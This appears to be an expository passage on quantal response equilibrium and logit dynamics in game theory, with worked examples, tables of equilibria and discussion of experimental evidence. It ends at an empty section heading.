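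Volpe argues that free-riding, in which students skip treatment because treated classmates are less likely to infect them, does not easily explain the Kenyan pattern. If students were free-riding, the estimates should depend on how much infection each group spreads, but they depend on whether students are alike. Imitation is a more natural explanation, although the method cannot show that any single influence is positive.

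The estimates are large enough that equal outcomes between groups may be unstable. In a Tennessee class where half the boys and half the girls succeed, the response slope is 1/4, so a difference in influence of 4.8 would multiply any gap between boys and girls by 1.2 per round. Equal success would then be unstable, though the standard errors also allow a factor below 1. In Kenya, with both younger groups at 75 per cent uptake, the factor would be about 2.6. Volpe reports that uptake often differed greatly between groups in the same school, and that the direction of the gap varied from school to school, as one would expect if small differences had grown.

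Shared circumstances that affect boys and girls differently could also explain both the gaps and the size of the estimates, because subtracting the girls' equation from the boys' removes only circumstances that affect both sexes equally. If some teachers are particularly good at teaching boys, the boys in their classes will do well together, and the method will attribute this to their influence on one another. Splitting the class does not help, because the boys in both parts have the same teacher. Volpe found no evidence that the estimates varied with recorded features of the classes, such as poverty or the teacher's experience, but those records might not show whether teachers treat boys and girls differently.

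## Games in which every player responds noisily

In the population model, everyone responds to the same average, and no single person's choice affects it. In a game between a few players, each player's payoff depends on what particular opponents do, and they may want a different outcome. For example, a goalkeeper wants to dive the way the penalty taker shoots, while the penalty taker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way.

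The standard solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choice probabilities at which no player could gain by changing their own. In equilibrium, players never choose an action if another has a higher expected payoff, however small the difference. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced this perfect response with a noisy one.

### Logit responses on all sides

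Let U_i(a) be player i's expected payoff from action a, given the probabilities with which the other players actually choose their actions. In a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player i chooses every action a with probability

P_i(a) = exp(βU_i(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU_i(b)).

Each player's choice probabilities follow the logit formula, with expected payoff as systematic utility. A player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on that player's own, so the equations for all players must hold at once. Players know how often their opponents choose each action, including the bad ones.

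If the noise in a QRE is error, players make mistakes but correctly allow for the mistakes of others. The noise can instead be a private part of each player's payoff, in which case nobody makes a mistake. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) point out in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* that a logit QRE is then an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, in which players see their own Gumbel terms and know only the distribution of everyone else's.

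At least one QRE exists for every finite β. The formula turns any list of choice probabilities into a new list, and a small change in the first list causes only a small change in the second. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged, and that list is a QRE.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

One of McKelvey and Palfrey's examples is a game from an experiment that Jack Ochs published in 1995. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins at (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), and Column wins otherwise. Each cell shows Row's payoff first.

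| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.1141, 0 | 0, 1.1141 |
| Down | 0, 1.1141 | 0.2785, 0 |

Row therefore wins four times as much with Up as with Down. The payoffs are not round numbers because McKelvey and Palfrey converted them into 1982 US cents, so β is measured in units of 1/cent.

Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up is worth 1.1141q to Row and Down is worth 0.2785(1 − q), a gap of 1.3926q − 0.2785. Left is worth 1.1141(1 − p) to Column and Right is worth 1.1141p, a gap of 1.1141(1 − 2p). A QRE must satisfy

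p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1.3926q − 0.2785)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1141β(1 − 2p))).

In the Nash equilibrium both gaps are zero, which gives p = 0.5 and q = 0.2.

We can solve the equations at β = 1 by starting from a guess that Column plays Left half the time. Row then plays Up 60.3 per cent of the time, and Column responds by playing Left 44.3 per cent of the time. That lowers Up to 58.4 per cent, which raises Left to 45.3 per cent. The probabilities settle at 58.7 per cent for Up and 45.2 per cent for Left. The next table gives the solutions for other values of β. Those for β = 1, 2 and 3 match the solutions in *Quantal response equilibria*, a guide to the Gambit software package for solving games.

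| β | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.7% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 61.7% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 21.7% |
| ∞ | 50% | 20% |

As β rises, Column moves steadily towards the Nash equilibrium, but Row first moves away from it. When both play at random, Up has a clear advantage for Row, while Column has no reason to prefer either action. Row therefore shifts towards Up first, and Column then shifts towards Right to exploit this. Up is worth 0.35 more than Down at β = 1, but only 0.02 more at β = 10. Beyond β ≈ 2.5, this advantage shrinks faster than β grows, so Row plays Up less often despite responding more sharply.

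### Why a player's own payoff matters

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time because this makes Column indifferent between Left and Right, which depends only on Column's payoffs. If Row's prize for Up and Left were 0.2785, the same as for Down and Right, both players would choose 50–50 in the Nash equilibrium and in the QRE at every β. Raising the prize to 1.1141 leaves Row's Nash probability of Up at 50 per cent and lowers Column's Nash probability of Left to 20 per cent. In the QRE at β = 2, the same increase raises Row's probability of Up to 61.8 per cent.

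*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) proves that this own-payoff effect doesn't depend on Gumbel noise. If the prize for Up rose but Row did not play Up more often, Column would have no reason to play Left less often. Up would then be worth more than before, and a player who responds to payoffs would choose it more often, which contradicts the assumption. Experiments with asymmetric matching pennies, including Ochs's, have found this effect.

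Adding random slips to a Nash equilibrium can't explain it. Suppose each player carries out the intended action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. If Column intends to play Left 16.7 per cent of the time, slips raise the observed frequency to 20 per cent, and Row is still indifferent. The observed frequencies stay at 50 and 20 per cent for any slip rate up to 40 per cent, because the players can adjust their intended play to offset the slips. In a QRE, the probability of a mistake depends on how much payoff it loses, so changing the payoffs changes how often players make mistakes.

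Noise can also move behaviour far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim an amount for a lost suitcase. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the one who claimed more also pays a fixed sum to the other. You always gain by undercutting an opponent whose claim you know, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest allowed claim. But if opponents' claims vary, lowering your own by a penny often loses a penny and only occasionally wins the fixed sum. Goeree and colleagues report that, for some versions of the game, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest claim.

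### From random play to a Nash equilibrium

In the table for matching pennies, the only QRE at β = 0 is for everybody to choose at random. As β rises, the equilibrium moves continuously until it reaches the Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, restate McKelvey and Palfrey's general result that if a sequence of QREs converges as β goes to infinity, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

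Games with several Nash equilibria have further branches. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the opponent chooses A with probability p, A is worth 3p − 1 more than B, so the QRE condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(3p − 1))).

| β | Probability of A in each QRE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | 98.0% |
| 4 | 2.4%, 23.5%, 99.97% |
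| 10 | under 0.01%, 30.6%, almost 100% |
| ∞ | 0%, 33.3%, 100% |

As in the population model, there are several equilibria only when β is high enough, here above about 3.11. At that value, two new equilibria appear together at p ≈ 0.12, and they separate as β rises. One approaches the Nash equilibrium in which both players choose B, and the other approaches the one in which both mix. Together they form a single curve that runs from one Nash equilibrium down to β ≈ 3.11, then turns back up towards the other. Bland and Turocy explain that every branch except the main one must turn like this, because in almost all games the number of QREs at a given β is odd and only the main branch extends back to random play.

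Following the main branch from β = 0 therefore selects one Nash equilibrium, here the one where both players choose A. McKelvey and Palfrey show that this method selects a unique equilibrium in almost all games.

The selected equilibrium is not always the one the players would prefer. Suppose two hunters can each go after a stag, worth 4 to each if both do so and nothing to a lone hunter, or a hare, worth 3 for certain. At β = 0 each chooses at random, so the stag has an expected value of 2, and a small increase in β moves both hunters towards the hare. The probability of choosing the stag never returns to one half, because the hare is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to do either. The path leads to both hunting hares, although each would earn more if both hunted the stag. In symmetric games with two players and two choices, the path always selects the best reply to an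 opponent who is equally likely to make either choice, which economists call the risk-dominant equilibrium.

This selection describes real behaviour only if players start out choosing almost at random and become sharper together. Two hunters with a high β who have always caught stags are also in a QRE.

The selection also depends on the kind of noise. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) follow the path for players who maximise β times their expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of their choice probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues studied this logarithmic alternative to entropy for individual choices. Dong and Zhang consider games in which players earn something only if they all choose the same action. With two players, the path leads to the action with the highest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs.

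Suppose action A pays 16 to the first player and 1 to the second, while action B pays 6.3 to each. The square roots add up to 5 for A and 5.02 for B, so the logarithmic path selects B. Solving the logit equations for the same game instead gives a path that ends with both players choosing A. At β = 0.3, the first player chooses A with probability 0.71 and the second with probability 0.42. As β rises, the first player's large payoff from A makes them more likely to choose it, which leads the second to choose it too.

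Dong and Zhang show that the square-root rule fails with three players. If A gives the players payoffs of 16, 1 and 1 and B gives each of them 4.41, the rule predicts B, but the path selects A. Their proof does not give a comparable rule for logit responses. A prediction based on the selected equilibrium therefore also depends on the noise distribution, even though the noise vanishes at the end of the path.

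### Fits to experimental data

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated β by finding the QRE that makes the observed choices most probable. The table shows their estimates for Ochs's experiment, which Turocy reproduced in *Doing statistical game theory* (2016).

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
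| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50% | 28.5% | 20% | infinite |

The model fits the third block almost perfectly, but in the first it overstates how often Row plays Up by 9 percentage points. Gambit reports a log-likelihood of −174.8 for the model in the first block. For the same 128 plays, tossing a coin for every choice gives −177.4 and the Nash equilibrium gives −182.2, so most of the model's advantage over Nash comes from allowing noise.

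The estimated β in the last block is infinite even though both players chose their better action less than half the time. Given what the opponents were doing, the better action was Up for Row and Left for Column. No QRE with a finite β has Row playing Up less than half the time, and the closest fit was the Nash equilibrium. Turocy also estimated β by a simpler method that calculates each action's payoff from the observed frequencies and fits the logit formula to those payoffs, with the same β for both players. This method gives β = 0 for the same four rounds.

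The simpler method avoids solving for an equilibrium, which is slow in large games. But Bland and Turocy warn that it turns the game into a set of unrelated decisions and can give misleading results in games where the equilibrium involves mixing. In 100 simulations of 50 plays each, with a true β of 1.5, Turocy's estimates averaged 1.50 by the equilibrium method and 1.35 by the simpler one. Individual estimates by the equilibrium method ranged from 0 to 5.2, so 50 plays of this game provide very little information about β.

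Repeatedly feeding each player's response into the other's solves the equations in the example at β = 1, but at β = 3 each round of responses moves further from the equilibrium. Gambit instead follows the path of equilibria from β = 0 in small steps.

### Larger payoffs and sharper players

Multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect in the logit formula as multiplying β by four. If β is 1 in the matching pennies game, quadrupling the prizes should raise the probability of Up from 58.7 to 60.7 per cent and cut the probability of Left from 45.2 to 27.8 per cent. In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested the effect of payoff size in similar asymmetric games and found little support for the prediction.

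McKelvey and Palfrey's earlier estimates also suggest that noise grows with the stakes. According to Turocy, they obtained a β of about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player and about 0.25 for one with five, again in cents of 1982. The difference between winning and losing was about 9 cents in the first game and 11 cents in the second, compared with at most 1.1 cents in Ochs's. The game with the largest prizes thus has the lowest β, but the games differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint.

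Goeree and colleagues cite clearer evidence from an experiment by Laury and Holt, in which choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. A power rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff raised to the power β, fitted these data better. With β = 1, the probability of picking $2 over $1 is two in three, the same as for picking $200 over $100. Under the logit formula with β = 1 per dollar, these probabilities are 73 per cent and virtually 100 per cent. A drawback of the power rule is that adding $100 to both $1 and $2 makes the choice almost random, while the logit probabilities don't change.

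McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that a model in which players differ in β fitted their data significantly better. Rogers and colleagues developed two versions of this idea. In the first, everybody knows the true distribution of β. In the second, players cannot imagine opponents with a β much higher than their own. The second version becomes the cognitive hierarchy model if some players choose at random and all the others respond perfectly to their beliefs. In that model, people reason a limited number of steps ahead and assume that others reason fewer.

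In new experiments, Rogers and colleagues found strong evidence that players differ, and that in some games they underestimate their opponents. But in most of the games the competing models fitted about equally well, which makes it hard to tell whether an unexpected choice comes from a noisy response or a wrong belief about the other player.

### What evidence could contradict QRE

So far the noise has been Gumbel and independent across actions, but McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition allows many other distributions. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further restrictions QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, as long as that behaviour gives every action a positive probability. Without such restrictions, a good fit to one game is therefore no evidence for the theory.

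Goeree and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose the better action has no noise, and the noise on the worse one is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This noise averages zero, but the person picks the worse action 90 per cent of the time. Any other frequency is possible if we change the 0.9 and adjust the −18 to keep the average at zero.

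Requiring the noise terms to have the same distribution does not restrict QRE's predictions if the terms can be correlated. Suppose the better action's noise is a random point on a circle of length 20, and the worse action's noise is the point 2 units further round. Each is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. The worse action's noise is higher by 2 in 90 per cent of cases and lower by 18 in the rest, so the person again picks the worse action nine times in ten. Haile and colleagues show that QRE can match any pattern of choices if the noise terms are assumed only to be independent, or only to be identically distributed.

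Both assumptions together do restrict it, and the logit model restricts it further. With one β for both players, the logit QREs of the matching pennies game lie on a single curve, and most combinations of p and q are far from it. How much this rules out depends on the game. In a three-action example from Haile and colleagues, logit QRE puts almost no probability on one action and allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as a particular one of them is at least as likely as the other.

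Goeree and colleagues responded with the idea of a regular QRE, which places four conditions on the responses themselves:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising the payoff of one action, with the others unchanged, makes that action more likely.
- Players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

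The last condition alone rules out most outcomes in matching pennies. If Row plays Up more than half the time, Up must be the better action for Row, so Column must play Left more than 20 per cent of the time. Right must then be the better action for Column, so Column must play Left less than 50 per cent of the time. If Row plays Up less than half the time, Column would have to play Left both less than 20 and more than 50 per cent of the time, which is impossible. Every regular QRE therefore lies in a region that covers 15 per cent of all combinations of p and q. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this region. The fourth block falls outside, but it covers only four rounds and the discrepancy may be due to chance.

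The fourth condition is plausible, but some reasonable kinds of noise violate it. Suppose the payoffs are 1, 2 and 3, and only the noise on the worst action is large, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Players then choose the worst action about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. This could happen if players find the worst action hard to judge but understand the other two well. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

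Haile and colleagues consider comparisons between games the most promising test. If the noise has the same distribution in two games, a change in payoffs has predictable effects, whatever that distribution is. Another test is to remove one of a player's actions and check that none of the remaining actions becomes less likely. This is the regularity condition that decoys violate in shops. In a game it applies only if the opponents' behaviour stays the same, so Haile and colleagues suggest games in which one player moves first. Removing one of the first player's actions does not change how the second player responds to those that remain.

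The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite a study by Capra and others in which one noise distribution explained how claims in the traveller's dilemma changed with the size of the penalty. They also cite work by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games. In another set of matching pennies games, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed noise but could fit the data by adding risk aversion.

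In a later primer, Goeree and colleagues call the objection irrelevant in practice because nearly all applications assume independent, identically distributed noise. That defence is fair, but it means those applications test QRE and the noise assumption together. If researchers estimate a new β for every game, they also give up much of what the theory predicts. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues have since proposed a version of QRE that predicts a set of possible outcomes, so researchers don't have to choose a particular response curve.

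### Payoffs estimated from a few observations

A player in a QRE knows the expected payoff of every action, which is a demanding assumption when players have met only a few opponents. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies large populations in which each person observes k randomly chosen others, treats them as representative, and applies the logit formula to the payoffs this sample implies. A sampling logit equilibrium is a set of population shares that reproduces itself when everyone chooses this way.

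Small samples can remove equilibria. Take the coordination game in which matching on A pays 2 and matching on B pays 1, with β = 4. Someone who sees a single person play A estimates that A is worth 2 more than B, and someone who sees B estimates that B is worth 1 more. If a share x of the population plays A, the condition is

x = x/(1 + exp(−2β)) + (1 − x)/(1 + exp(β)).

This equation is linear in x, so it has only one solution, 98.2 per cent, whereas the ordinary logit model has three equilibria at this β. In the ordinary model, players have no reason to switch to A if nearly everybody plays B. With samples of one, the few who play A by chance have a large influence, because players who observe A choose B only 0.03 per cent of the time, while those who observe B choose A 1.8 per cent of the time.

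Osawa proves that with samples of one, every population game has a single equilibrium, which the population approaches from any starting point. With samples of two, the same holds for all games with two actions. In coordination games where a particular action is the better reply whenever at least one person in the sample plays it, the population settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium as β goes to infinity. This selection does not depend on starting from random play, whereas selection along the QRE path does.

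Sampling also biases choices towards actions whose payoffs are hard to estimate. Suppose one action pays 2 against half of the population and 0 against the other half, and two other actions always pay 1. All three have the same expected payoff, so the ordinary logit formula gives each a probability of one third. With β = 2 and a sample of one, people who estimate the first action's payoff as 2 choose it 78.7 per cent of the time, and people who estimate it as 0 choose it 6.3 per cent of the time. The average is 42.5 per cent, which is more than one third because an estimate of 2 raises the probability by more than an estimate of 0 lowers it.

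Osawa calls this the variance premium. For large samples it is proportional to β²/k, so sharper choosers need more observations to keep it small. In the example, ten observations would reduce the action's share to about 35 per cent. Payoffs that respond nonlinearly to the population shares create a second premium, because the average payoff across samples then differs from the payoff at the average sample. With large samples, behaviour is approximately an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include both premiums.

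Osawa cites experimental comparisons by Selten and Chmura in which models with sampling often fitted behaviour better than QRE. If people rely on small samples, an analyst who fits an ordinary QRE may therefore mistake errors in their information for noise in their choices, or for a preference for actions with variable payoffs.

### Authors who choose strategies that others can read

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applies the same equations to a choice between written strategies, each a short rule for when to share. In every encounter, one strategy acts as dictator and, taking the other's text into account, either splits 60 units equally or keeps everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. An amount v has utility ln(1 + v), so sharing gives each side a utility of 3.43, while keeping everything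 gives the dictator 4.11 and the other 0.

Glass compared nine strategies. Selfish always takes and Generous always shares. Mirror shares with any strategy that would share with it. Two others also depend on how their opponents treat third parties. Cooperation coalition punishes strategies that share with takers, so it punishes Generous. Chivalry treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer, so it punishes those who take from Generous.

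A strategy's payoff is its average total utility from meeting another author's strategy once in each role. As in the population model with many options, an equilibrium is a set of shares that stays the same when authors choose by the logit formula.

One interpretation is that authors want a high payoff but also have private, Gumbel-distributed reasons for preferring some strategies. Glass notes that the equilibrium is then formally a logit QRE of the game in which authors choose what to submit.

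Everyone submitting Selfish is a Nash equilibrium, because no other strategy earns more against a population that always takes. But it is not a QRE at any finite β, because a QRE gives every strategy a positive share. Cooperation coalition therefore earns more than Selfish overall, since it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. At β = 1, Selfish has a share of only 1.6 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent for Mirror.

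At β = 20 there are two stable equilibria. In the first, about a third of the authors choose Mirror, about a third choose Cooperation coalition, and about a third choose a strategy that shares only with reciprocators. Almost none choose Generous. In the second, 30 per cent choose Mirror, 19 per cent choose Chivalry, and Generous and two other strategies have 17 per cent each. About 80 per cent of 2,000 random starting points led to the first equilibrium.

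The first equilibrium has the advantage because Cooperation coalition earns slightly more than Chivalry in an evenly mixed population, 6.556 against 6.406 per encounter. At β = 1 this difference would make authors only 1.16 times as likely to choose Cooperation coalition as Chivalry. At β = 20 it makes them 20 times as likely, so Chivalry nearly vanishes before its punishment of Cooperation coalition can have much effect.

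GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the payoffs don't depend much on which model reads the texts. They do depend on which strategies are available, and Glass warns that adding one could create or remove an equilibrium. The equilibrium in which Chivalry survives disappears if about 11 per cent of authors care about everyone's total utility instead of their own.

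## How noisy choices evolve when people keep revising them

An equilibrium describes choices that reproduce themselves, but not how a group reaches them or how long that takes. In logit dynamics, players keep revising their choices by the logit formula, given what the others are currently doing. The outcome depends on how sharply players respond and how many revise at once.

### One player at a time

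The economist Lawrence Blume introduced the standard version in 1993. At each step, one player drawn at random chooses again by the logit formula, taking everyone else's current action as fixed. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) defines the process this way and gives its long-run behaviour for an important class of games.

In the earlier coordination game, matching on A gives each player a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives 1. With β = 1, a player chooses A with probability 0.88 if their partner currently plays A, and 0.27 if their partner plays B.

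This is a potential game, which means that a single function Φ of all players' actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Here Φ is 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 if they differ. For example, a player who switches from B to A to match their partner gains 2, and Φ rises from 0 to 2.

In a potential game, the long-run share of time that the players spend in a combination of actions x is

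π(x) = exp(βΦ(x)) / Σ_y exp(βΦ(y)),

where the sum runs over all combinations. This is the logit formula again, applied to the whole group instead of one person.

| | Potential | Share of time, β = 1 | Share of time, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 2 | 61.0% | 94.8% |
| Both play B | 1 | 22.5% | 4.7% |
| They differ | 0 | 16.5% | 0.5% |

To see why, compare two combinations x and y that differ only in one player's action. When that player revises, the probability of moving from x to y is exp(β(Φ(y) − Φ(x))) times the probability of moving from y to x. If the group spends time in proportion to exp(βΦ), its time in y is the same factor times its time in x, so moves from x to y are as frequent as moves back. This holds for every such pair, so the shares of time do not change.

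*Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* calls this long-run distribution the logit equilibrium, a name that other authors use for a QRE, which is different. In the QRE at β = 1, each player independently chooses A with probability 0.804, so both play B only 3.8 per cent of the time. Under logit dynamics, both play B 22.5 per cent of the time, because each player responds to the partner's current choice rather than the partner's average behaviour, and so has a reason to stay with B once both are playing it.

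### How long the favoured outcome takes to arrive

As β rises, the pair spends nearly all its time at the combination with the highest potential. But a high β also makes people less likely to leave any equilibrium, including the worse one. When both play B, whoever revises next would lose 1 by switching to A, so they switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)). The average wait until somebody leaves is therefore 1 + exp(β) revisions.

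| β | Average wait to leave B-B | Average wait to leave A-A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 revisions | 8.4 revisions |
| 3 | 21 revisions | 404 revisions |
| 10 | 22,000 revisions | 485 million revisions |

Once one player has switched from B to A, the partner will probably follow if the partner revises next, but if the first player revises again, that player will probably return to B. Each is equally likely to get the next turn, so the average wait to reach A-A is about twice the wait to leave B-B, or 44,000 revisions at β = 10. If each player reconsidered once a week, this would take more than 400 years. The formula for π(x) implies that such a pair will spend 99.995 per cent of its time at A-A in the long run, but it doesn't help predict what the pair will do in the next decade.

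Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) prove in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* that, in potential games, the time a group needs to approach its long-run behaviour can grow exponentially with β and with the largest difference in potential. The exception is when every player has a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the others do. This time then stays below a fixed limit however high β is, because nobody has to act against their own interest to reach the outcome.

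The time a group takes to settle down can also grow exponentially with the number of players, as *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) found for some games. The paper suggests studying what groups do before then.

How long a large group takes to switch from B to A depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose 100 people all play the coordination game with each other, and everyone currently plays B. A earns more than B only when more than a third of the others choose it, so about 33 people would have to switch at a loss before the rest had a reason to follow. Now suppose the same people form a ring and each plays only with their two neighbours. If one person switches to A, each neighbour faces one A and one B and earns 2 by choosing A but only 1 by choosing B. One of these neighbours has a two in three chance of revising before the first person does, and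 at high β that neighbour will almost certainly switch. From then on, A spreads along the ring. Auletta and colleagues prove in general that convergence is much faster on a ring than when everybody interacts with everybody.

### Where the formula fails

The potential determines the long-run outcome only if it measures every player's gains and losses in the right units. Suppose the first player gets 5 and the second gets 2 if both choose A, the first gets 1 and the second gets 4 if both choose B, and both get nothing if their choices differ. This is a potential game whose potential is 1 higher at A-A than at B-B. At β = 3, the pair spends 95 per cent of its time at A-A.

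Tripling the first player's payoffs, to 15 and 3, leaves each player's best replies unchanged, but at β = 3 the pair now spends 95 per cent of its time at B-B. Before the change, the easiest way out of B-B was for the first player to switch at a loss of 1. That loss is now 3, so the switch is much rarer. The easiest way out of A-A is still for the second player to switch at a loss of 2. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010) show in *The logit-response dynamics* that outside games with an exact potential, logit dynamics may fail to select the outcome that maximises a more loosely defined potential. They also study how far the selected equilibrium depends on who can revise when.

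When people revise simultaneously, the formula can fail even if an exact potential exists. For example, suppose two people meet in a corridor and each get 1 if they step to different sides and 0 if they step to the same side. With one revision at a time and β = 3, they are on different sides 95 per cent of the time. If both revise at every step, they are on different sides only half the time in the long run, at any finite β. When they are on the same side, both are likely to move to the other side together and then back again, and a higher β makes this back-and-forth last longer.

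Simultaneous revision disrupts coordination less in the first coordination game. At β = 3, both players still choose A 90 per cent of the time, but their choices differ 9.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when they revise one at a time.

### Costly deviations in coordination experiments

The waiting times are based on the assumption that people deviate from their best reply less often when they would lose more by doing so. In some older models of revision, every deviation is equally likely. Leaving A-A would then be no harder than leaving B-B in the pair's game, so the assumption affects which outcome the model selects.

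Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, tested this with people playing coordination games in networks. Participants chose the best reply to the current situation in 96 per cent of decisions, and they deviated less often when deviating meant a larger loss. This broadly supports the logit assumption. But deviation rates also varied with the payoffs people had recently received, in a way that suggests trial and error, and some individuals deviated more than others.

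In contrast, Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a pattern of deviations that does not fit the logit formula. They had 240 students in Hong Kong play for 200 rounds in groups of 20. Everyone gained from choosing the same action as others, but part of each group preferred to coordinate on a and the rest on b. Students deviated from the best reply to the previous round in 7.6 per cent of choices, and less often as the session went on. The deviation rate depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation, whereas under the logit formula only the difference between the two matters.

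This evidence against the formula is weaker than it looks. For students with the same preference and the same best reply, both payoffs depend only on how many others chose a, so one always falls as the other rises. To separate the effects of the two payoffs, Lim and Neary have to compare different types of students or different situations, which may also differ in other ways.

Their other findings are harder to reconcile with logit dynamics. When a was the best reply in one version of the game, students who preferred a deviated 2.25 per cent of the time and those who preferred b deviated 20.85 per cent of the time. Part of this difference arises because the second type loses less by deviating. If everyone else chooses a, the first type loses 0.57 and the second loses 0.33. But with these losses, a β that makes the first type deviate 2.25 per cent of the time makes the second deviate only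 about 10 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the groups were not always at this equilibrium.

Students in the same version deviated 53 per cent of the time if they had just deviated, and 3 per cent of the time if they had just chosen the best reply. Some said afterwards that they had wanted to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. Logit dynamics draws new noise at every revision, so it cannot produce this persistence unless people also differ in their tastes or sharpness. Persistent deviators make it easier for a group to leave an equilibrium, because the first to deviate can keep doing so until others join. Lim and Neary's groups moved from the territory of one equilibrium to that of another between 5 and 27 times per session.

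*Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) notes that Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less often from the best reply when it was the option they preferred. The paper analyses an "intentional" logit rule, under which people deviate towards outcomes they like. Under this rule, the easiest way out of an equilibrium leads to the outcome preferred by the population whose deviations cause the change.

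Rare deviations can decide what a whole group does. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) describe 20 people in a ring who choose red or blue. Each gets 1 for every match with the two nearest people on either side, plus a bonus for choosing their own favourite colour, and the favourites alternate around the ring. If everyone starts with their favourite and always chooses the best reply, nobody changes. But with a bonus of 1, the two blue-lovers on either side of a red-lover can convert the entire ring to red if both switch once. Each then has three red neighbours, as does the next blue-lover along, so red spreads in both directions. With a bonus of 3, the two return to blue and nobody else switches.

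In the laboratory, 96 per cent of decisions were best replies, but a model that allowed only best replies failed to predict the group outcomes. Adding random deviations improved the predictions considerably, and the model also correctly predicted when deviations would matter. A second experiment supported the idea that patterned deviations can lead to quite different outcomes from random ones.

### People who prefer to differ

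The corridor problem also arises in large populations. Suppose a city has two bridges and commuters prefer the emptier one. The model of cyclists and drivers still applies, except that the feedback strength J enters with a minus sign. Let m run from −1, when everyone takes the south bridge, to +1, when everyone takes the north bridge. If there is no built-in preference and everybody responds to yesterday's traffic, today's average is

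m′ = tanh(−βJm).

The only equilibrium is an even split, m = 0. Near it, tanh(−βJm) is close to −βJm, so each day a small imbalance changes sign and its size is multiplied by βJ. The imbalance dies out if βJ is below 1 and grows if βJ is above 1.

If βJ = 1.5 and 55 per cent of people use the north bridge on the first day, the share on the following days is 43, 61, 34 and 72 per cent, and it eventually alternates between 7 and 93 per cent. By then, nearly everyone chooses the bridge that was less crowded the day before, which makes it the crowded one. Congestion would be lower if people responded less strongly to the previous day's traffic.

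If only a fraction r of commuters reconsider each day and the rest repeat their choice, the equation becomes

m′ = (1 − r)m + r tanh(−βJm).

Near the even split, an imbalance is now multiplied by 1 − r(1 + βJ). The split is stable as long as this number is above −1, which means βJ < 2/r − 1.

| Share who reconsider each day | Even split is stable up to |
|---|---|
| Everyone | βJ = 1 |
| Half | βJ = 3 |
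| A tenth | βJ = 19 |
| Continuous gradual revision | no limit |

If half the commuters revise their choice each day and βJ = 1.5, a 55 per cent share falls to 48.8 the next day, then rises to 50.3 and soon settles. When people revise continuously, m changes at the rate tanh(−βJm) − m, so it always moves towards zero. It cannot overshoot because people who revise a moment later already see the effect of earlier revisions.

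When people prefer to conform, the speed of revision has no such effect. The multiplier is 1 − r + rβJ, which exceeds 1 exactly when βJ exceeds 1, whatever the value of r. Tipping points therefore depend only on the strength of the feedback, while the cycles also require many people to act on the same outdated information.

### A market that moves from calm to chaos

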